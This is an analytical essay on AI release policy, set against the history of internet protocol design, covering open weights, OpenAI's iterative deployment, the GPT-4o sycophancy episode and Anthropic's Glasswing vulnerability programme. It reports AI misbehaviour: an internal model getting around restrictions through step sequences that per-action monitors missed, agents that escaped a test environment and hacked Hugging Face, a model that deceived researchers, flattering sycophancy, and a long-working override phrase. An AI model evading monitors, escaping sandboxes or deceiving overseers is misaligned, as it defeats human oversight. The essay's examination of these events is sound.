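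President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* compared the recommendations to the light regulation of the early internet. But by July 2026 the same administration was finishing its voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, which fits poorly with a permissionless approach.

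Cruz's main evidence is a comparison of the American and EU economies. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that they were virtually identical in size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He blames Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" approach to the internet. But he also attributes part of the gap to the shale boom, which had nothing to do with internet regulation. Population growth, exchange rates and access to investment affect the comparison too. The figures are consistent with his explanation, but they don't show how much of the gap internet regulation caused.

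The White House's 1997 Framework also came too late to show whether the protocols should have been safer before the public arrived. By then, TCP/IP had already beaten OSI and was open to commerce. The Framework dealt with taxes, contracts, payments and privacy, and may have been excellent policy for online shops. While the design was still easy to change, the American government was paying for the network and ordering its contractors to use it, rather than leaving it to the market.

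### The open-weights letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. It begins with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. The signatories point out that such software now supports most of the internet and critical military systems, and say that the United States faces "a similar choice" about AI.

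A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that officials in Washington then raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to spend more on computing power and shared tools for researchers.

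Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter. The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI joined within a day, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter.

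Many of the signatories stand to gain. Shepard notes that wider use of open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were missing from the list at first, would benefit most from a crackdown. Two of those three then signed, so commercial interest doesn't predict very well who signed. Signing was also easy, since it committed nobody to releasing a model.

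The final version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), keeps the security argument that outsiders can find and fix flaws only in systems they can examine. It argues that closed models can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Attackers already use advanced AI, it argues, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories say that open-source software has shown "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

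The internet's history supports the claim that open release helps people find flaws. Steven Bellovin could describe the flaws in TCP/IP in 1989 because the protocols were public. But finding the flaws did not fix them, and some remain today.

Flaws are harder to locate in open weights than in open-source code. A programmer can read source code and point to the faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can't simply read off what is wrong, even though having the weights lets them run many tests that a hosted model doesn't permit. Users may also have less reason to accept a repair. A company that runs a web server wants the patch because the flaw endangers the company, whereas somebody using a model to attack other people has no reason to replace it with a safer version. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control"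 and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Their precedent is strongest for flaws that hurt a model's own users, and weakest for misuse.

### Clark's verdict and his regrets

David Clark, whose 1988 paper listed the internet's design goals, said "without apology" in July 2026 that "the benefit of the Internet has outweighed the bad parts" (Woods 2026, *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*). He hopes the same will be true of AI.

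Clark has several regrets, however. In 1995 an economist told him that the internet was really about routing money and that he had botched the protocols for it. Clark hadn't designed any, which was the economist's point, and he came to agree. Because the designers left payment out of a deliberately decentralised system, companies such as Facebook solved the problem themselves and built huge businesses on the solution. The designers also never properly settled how people should prove who they are, and Clark thinks AI agents now make this urgent.

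He had expected hackers, but he failed to foresee that powerful companies would manipulate people by exploiting human instincts for their own ends. He also thinks that regulators "came too late to the party" and knew too little, and that governments are moving faster on AI because they remember this. He sees one advantage for AI, which is that one company is less likely to dominate the market because people can use different chatbots without losing touch with each other.

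Clark is weighing the internet's benefits against its harms rather than comparing it with a safer internet. Not all of his regrets support putting safeguards first, either. A designer who had spent extra years on security in the 1970s would have guarded against hackers and missed the manipulation that Clark regrets.

### Would a safer network have lost?

The internet is the network that won, so arguing from its success is survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by the cases where it worked. Russell made a version of this error himself. He told IEEE Spectrum that he first wrote about OSI as a foil, because internet veterans had described it that way, and that he revised his view after OSI veterans contacted him.

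Defenders of early release can reply that in this case we can study the loser. OSI had the backing of governments, the telephone companies and most of the computer industry, and still lost to something simpler that people could use at once. That is a reasonable reply, but their account fits other losers less well. Pouzin's research network, Cyclades, had the packet design that Cerf and his colleague Bob Kahn later drew on. The French government cut its funding between 1975 and 1978, after Pouzin had quarrelled publicly with the telephone authorities. Cyclades had the simple design too, but it lacked a patron like the Pentagon.

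Even without survivorship bias, the internet could have succeeded despite its insecurity rather than because of it. Levilion's customers chose TCP/IP because it was free and ready. A more secure version would have attracted them too if it had also been free and ready and the protection had not been a burden. Keys for every user might have driven people away, as Cerf fears, but the unpredictable starting numbers that Bellovin recommended in 1989 would have required no effort from users. The argument from OSI is persuasive against safeguards like user keys but has little force against ones that don't burden users.

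In *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet*, Julian Morris (2026) puts the burden of proof on the internet's critics, asking what better internet they have in mind and whether a government would have designed it. He argues that entrepreneurs supplied protections as people came to need them. Netscape developed encryption for web pages, eBay let buyers rate sellers, and other companies built tests to keep out automated programs. He expects entrepreneurs to do the same for AI, starting with ways to check whether an image is genuine.

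Morris is right that critics should name their alternative, but defenders should too, because "a safer internet would have failed" is also a claim about a network that nobody built. His history of the repairs is also too simple. He writes that none of these innovations came from a government committee, but web encryption depends on digital certificates, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the standard for those certificates, X.509, survives from OSI. The entrepreneurs who built encryption into the browser therefore relied partly on the work of the committees they had beaten.

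His better point is that use reveals which protections people need. Netscape's encryption was first used for high-value transactions and spread as it became cheaper. The designers of the 1970s could hardly have planned for credit cards on web pages. OpenAI similarly argues that it learns from releasing its own models. This is a strong defence of going ahead in the 1970s, but it is much less convincing for the years after 1989, when Bellovin had published his list of flaws, few of the public were online yet, and OSI, the rival that might have benefited from a delay, was already faltering.

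## Releasing in steps to learn about risk

OpenAI has a safety policy based on the idea that use reveals which protections people need. It calls the policy iterative deployment, which means releasing AI models in steps to learn from each release about the safety of the next.

The argument for releasing in steps starts from the limits of testing. A developer can test a model only for failures that somebody has thought of, in conditions that differ from real use, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Once people use the model, they run into failures that the tests missed. The developer repairs what it can, writes new tests and trains the next model to avoid the same failures. Meanwhile, companies, governments and the public get a chance to adjust to a slightly more capable technology, which they would not have if a developer worked in secret for years and then released something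 far more powerful.

Releasing in steps works only if any harm along the way is small enough to recover from. Somebody also has to notice each failure and tell the developer, who has to be willing to act on it. And the next model has to resemble the current one, or the lessons won't carry over.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It instead released a version less than a tenth of the size, and said the decision was an experiment and might be wrong. According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), many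 academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. The term usually means giving one model to a few chosen users first and widening access as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this with the largest versions of GPT-2, which it shared with selected researchers. Meanwhile it published larger and larger versions for everyone in May, August and November.

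The researchers' findings influenced the later steps. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model.

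OpenAI had limited control over this process. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. Because OpenAI published the model's weights, it could not reverse a release, only decline to make the next one.

### The misuse that came instead

OpenAI hosted its next model, GPT-3, and from June 2020 outside developers used it by sending requests over the internet. This let the company watch for misuse and cut people off. Access began with a small group of users and a waiting list.

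OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company found over the next two years. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, but many of them wanted it for other purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI's experience with one safeguard is especially good evidence for learning from use. Earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. More time in the laboratory might not have corrected this mistake, because it was a wrong guess about what other people would do.

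OpenAI could have avoided another mistake without releasing anything. It admitted that it filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model as an internal research project.

By 2023 OpenAI had settled on its main argument for releasing in steps, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that society needs time to adjust to increasingly capable AI. But the company reported spending more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, said later models might need longer, and called for regulation to ensure that developers rigorously evaluate powerful systems.

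### A series of steps or a sudden leap

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the policy a broader justification in early 2025. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could only practise for that moment by treating existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI said this was why it had held back GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point on a continuous path of increasingly useful systems. It wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" on this view, because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

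Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in the release of GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting its history. Nolan quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap.

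The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In a May update, OpenAI explained that releasing GPT-2 in stages would let people assess the models and evaluate the effects of each release. OpenAI did not mention a leap to AGI in any of its posts about GPT-2 that year. But it developed the plan as it went. In February the company had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described staged release as a change of position. Brundage was also defending his own work, since he is listed first among the May update's authors.

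He also thought the statement made people who raise concerns look alarmist and required them to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". Nobody could have known in February 2019 that the feared misuse of GPT-2 would not appear by the end of the year, and a precaution can be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this described OpenAI, whose new systems might differ greatly from the ones before. Even if AI improves continuously for years, the public can see it improve in jumps, because the developer chooses when to release. So a cautious developer that delays a release while it keeps improving its models eventually gives the public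 a larger change.

### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI's next well-known failure came from an update that it expected to be fairly subtle. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

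OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, but people sometimes prefer agreement to good advice. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

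Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no specific test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

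By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its review process and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

The episode shows that a company can miss a serious fault despite several kinds of testing, and that it can repair a hosted model very quickly. It is weaker evidence that the company had to release the model to find the fault. Some testers had noticed that something was wrong, and a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI could have written beforehand, might well have caught it. Approval from users was also an unreliable guide, since it had helped to cause the fault and was then part of the reason OpenAI released the model. The case also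 complicates Trager's advice, because minor changes to the model's training caused a major change in its behaviour. Small steps still have the advantage of leaving the developer a recent version to go back to.

### A release inside the company

A developer can also learn from use before the public has access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of people inside the company and monitored what happened.

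The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence did something its users would not have approved. OpenAI had designed many of its controls to check one action at a time, so they could miss such sequences.

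OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and it built a monitor that tracks the whole task and can interrupt it. It then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

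Iterative deployment worked here much as its supporters describe, though the account is OpenAI's own. The rerun was only a rough comparison, because the model doesn't necessarily attempt the same thing twice. The case also supports Trager's concern, because the model's persistence was new and tests suited to shorter tasks did not reveal what it would do.

OpenAI's experience supports staged release more than early public release, because OpenAI learned from a small group that it could watch. A supporter of safeguards first could reasonably call the exercise an unusually realistic test before release. Even so, one of the model's actions had effects outside the company that OpenAI could not completely undo.

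### The comparison with drug trials

Public releases are harder to defend on these grounds, because most people who encounter the failures have not agreed to help find them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Fortune in 2025 that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". The philosopher Moti Mizrahi had made a similar objection in 2023 in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill. He argued that nobody would take seriously a pharmaceutical company that sold a drug with known safety problems and promised to deal with them through "gradual iterative deployment". Before selling a drug, a company must show that it is safe and effective in trials on volunteers who know what they are agreeing to, and Mizrahi wanted the same for AI.

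He also wrote that releasing a product repeatedly does nothing to make it safer, which goes too far. OpenAI had already changed its defences against misuse in response to how people used GPT-3. Drug trials are also a way to learn in steps, and Mizrahi notes that researchers keep studying a drug in a larger population after its approval. The important differences are that trial participants consent and that a company can't approve its own drug. OpenAI itself decided to release the GPT-4o update, and it didn't tell users beforehand. It later said it would sometimes let people opt in to an early trial, which would provide some of the missing consent.

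Trials with volunteers would also miss some of the harm. A drug acts on the person who takes it, but a language model can harm people who never use it, such as those who receive spam written with it. Spammers are unlikely to volunteer for a controlled study or to behave normally in one. Such a trial would probably not have found the kind of misuse that surprised OpenAI in 2020 and 2021.

### How the internet learned from attacks

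The internet's users also learned from failures, but nobody had planned the process. Many administrators learned of the flaws behind the Morris worm when it broke into their machines, and each site then had to get the patches and install them itself. In April 2025, by contrast, one company restored the older version of GPT-4o, and its users didn't have to install anything.

OpenAI could act that quickly partly because it was undoing a recent change. A rollback removes only the faults that the previous version didn't have. The stock phrase that told OpenAI's models to disregard their earlier instructions kept working for 22 months, although the company could change its models at any time. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the software vendors of 1988, who could offer a patch but could not make anyone install it.

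Anybody could study the internet's protocols, which made their flaws easier to find. With a hosted model, the developer holds most of the evidence about what happens when people use it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only the companies can see records of users' conversations and reports of safety incidents, and that they have commercial reasons to play down what they find.

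They also examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concerned models before release. Only about 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Companies may learn a good deal that they never publish, so these figures don't show that they ignore what happens after release. But if the important lessons come from use, outsiders have seen surprisingly few of them.

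Learning from use works best for failures that the people affected can recognise. The worm slowed computers so badly that administrators noticed within hours. But a person who makes a bad decision because a chatbot agreed with it may never suspect the chatbot, and so may suffer harm without reporting anything that others could learn from.

### Reporting flaws before attackers use them

In computer security, coordinated disclosure is a way to learn about flaws without waiting for an attack. Someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the maker of the product, keeps it secret for a limited time, often 90 days, while the maker prepares a patch, and then publishes the details. The secrecy gives users time to protect themselves before most attackers know about the flaw, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring it. If a flaw affects several companies' products, a neutral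 organisation can pass the report to all of them. DARPA set up the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, within weeks of the Morris worm, and such teams have coordinated responses to flaws ever since.

OpenAI borrowed from this practice in 2019, when it called its partial release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for much the same thing. The resemblance was loose, because security researchers keep quiet to give someone time to write a patch. No patch would stop GPT-2 from writing propaganda, since it used the same ability to write everything else. The delay gave researchers time to study the model and work on detecting its output.

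Flaws that outsiders find in released models are a closer match. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard format for reporting them, a programme at each developer to receive the reports, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. It also proposed a shared way to distribute reports, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's. Strauss and colleagues would go further and give independent researchers regular access to data on how AI systems behave in use. They think companies would probably need some protection from lawsuits before agreeing to this. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers incident response and disclosure alongside the company's other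 safeguards.

The 90-day deadline is hard to apply to AI. It makes sense for software because the maker can usually write a patch in that time, but an AI developer may have no reliable fix when someone finds a way around its model's safety training. Publishing the flaw would then help attackers more than users, while keeping it secret would leave people relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

### Deciding not to take the next step

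OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* limits learning by release for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in these areas until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. The policy for these dangers was already safeguards first, although OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

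These limits began to affect OpenAI's actions in 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the government asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving each customer's access. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks.

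In August OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Days earlier OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

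OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed that it had reached the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections against harmful use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also gave businesses access first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already taken this approach with Project Glasswing.

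Less than four weeks later, OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. News reports disagreed about whether the company had delayed or dropped the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

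The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to act on bad news even when doing so put it at some disadvantage. But internal testing exposed the problem, so the case supports checking before release more than learning from the public. It also shows how little time the public now has to adapt. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, whereas it had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a major improvement in about a month.

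On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In May 2025 Altman had told the Senate that European-style government approval before release would be "disastrous". He and Brockman now wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, and OpenAI has said it will also seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

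The proposal keeps the idea of moving in steps but reverses the burden of proof that Brundage complained about. It would also give companies a way to measure the steps, which is needed to answer Trager's objection. The measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity may track a model's general ability, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, which were the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

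## Giving defenders access first, and making society resilient

A developer that gives businesses early access to a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, expects a dangerous ability to spread and tries to get it to defenders first. Others think protection should depend less on what developers do with their models. They want to strengthen likely targets, such as hospitals and power grids, no matter whose model an attacker uses. Both groups doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands for long.

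### Project Glasswing

The main test of the defenders-first idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

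Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and feared that some would release them carelessly. If defenders found and fixed the flaws first, attackers using those models would have fewer left to exploit.

The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The programs' maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

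For many flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. This let the company back up its claims without helping attackers.

As with GPT-2, people disagreed about whether the danger justified the restriction. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought it did, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, noticed that Anthropic had offered little evidence at first and wondered whether the project was mostly marketing.

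On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also wrote that general release of a model this capable would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

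A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to mythos.one, a website about the Mythos models, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, while a version called Mythos 5 lifted those safeguards in some areas for trusted partners. The public got a model of the same class, but without free use of its most dangerous skills. Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a permanent programme with three levels of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Security professionals can now apply to use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer restrictions.

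### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and VulnCheck noted the number of possible flaws at that time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
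| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from about 6 percent to about 12 percent, but seven in eight still had none.

Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about the flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each possible flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast the whole process moves, and that it knows of confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

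Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Poireault adds that another 4,866 flaws had reached maintainers without a recorded fix. Garrity found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September, and called the numbers damning.

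Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's figures and found that the two totals measure different things. Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marks 217 as "fixed". The larger total, 629, counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a patch for, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Garrity's total is therefore too low as a count of patches, and his figure of 15 has the same weakness. Neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, which may be where the programme helped most. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its products.

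Garrity has a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers who join can receive unchecked findings. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without review by an outside firm.

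Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Of 34 reports from Anthropic whose status curl had published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on nine. This is consistent with the 94 percent rate, which covers only findings the outside firms checked, but it shows how much work the firms had been sparing maintainers. Claude also tends to overstate the danger. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, it rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Because curl receives so many reports from all sources, since late October it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, which means giving up the secrecy of coordinated disclosure for those flaws.

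AI might eventually relieve the shortage of people by writing the patches as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which is worse than an obvious failure because the maintainer may believe the problem is solved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and most flaws are easier to fix than these six, but the result is still a reason to keep a skilled person checking AI-written patches.

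### What attackers did meanwhile

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a shared list that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, helps show whether defenders are gaining ground. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, by VulnCheck's count, the catalogue gained its 100,000th entry of 2026 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 entries in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to people searching for flaws with AI. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks the figures, points out that part of the growth is because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

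VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5 percent. Most of the growth therefore came from outside Glasswing's open-source work, as many researchers and companies used their own AI tools. They could keep searching for flaws even though access to one model was restricted.

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share holds while the total number of vulnerabilities doubles, the number exploited doubles too. Google, which uses a narrower count, also found an increase. It recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

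In July a VulnCheck researcher had said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Google's researchers described how defenders' discoveries could help attackers. Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see what the patch repaired, and attackers are getting better at using AI to do this. They can then attack people who haven't installed the patch. A programme that produces more patches protects organisations that install them quickly, but it may leave slower ones worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

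Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. By itself, the low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

### How long a head start, and for whom

Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after Glasswing began, which is shorter than even the usual 90-day deadline for fixing a single flaw. But Fable 5 did not give everyone the abilities that Anthropic had withheld, so a fairer measure of the defenders' head start is how long it took before attackers could get similar abilities from someone else.

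In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had "Critical" cyber capabilities but also protections against misuse. Moonshot had released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, but the company's comparison with the best American models doesn't establish that Kimi K3 was equally good at hacking.

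The head start was much too short for open-source maintainers to patch the flaws Anthropic reported, though it may have been long enough for the most urgent repairs. Between May and November, they patched about 100 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, although maintainers will probably decide that some need no fix.

Other people were finding the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. Garrity thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find and fix the flaw first. That helps the software's users, but if honest researchers can rediscover a flaw, attackers probably can too. Keeping Anthropic's findings secret may therefore have protected users for less time than the company hoped.

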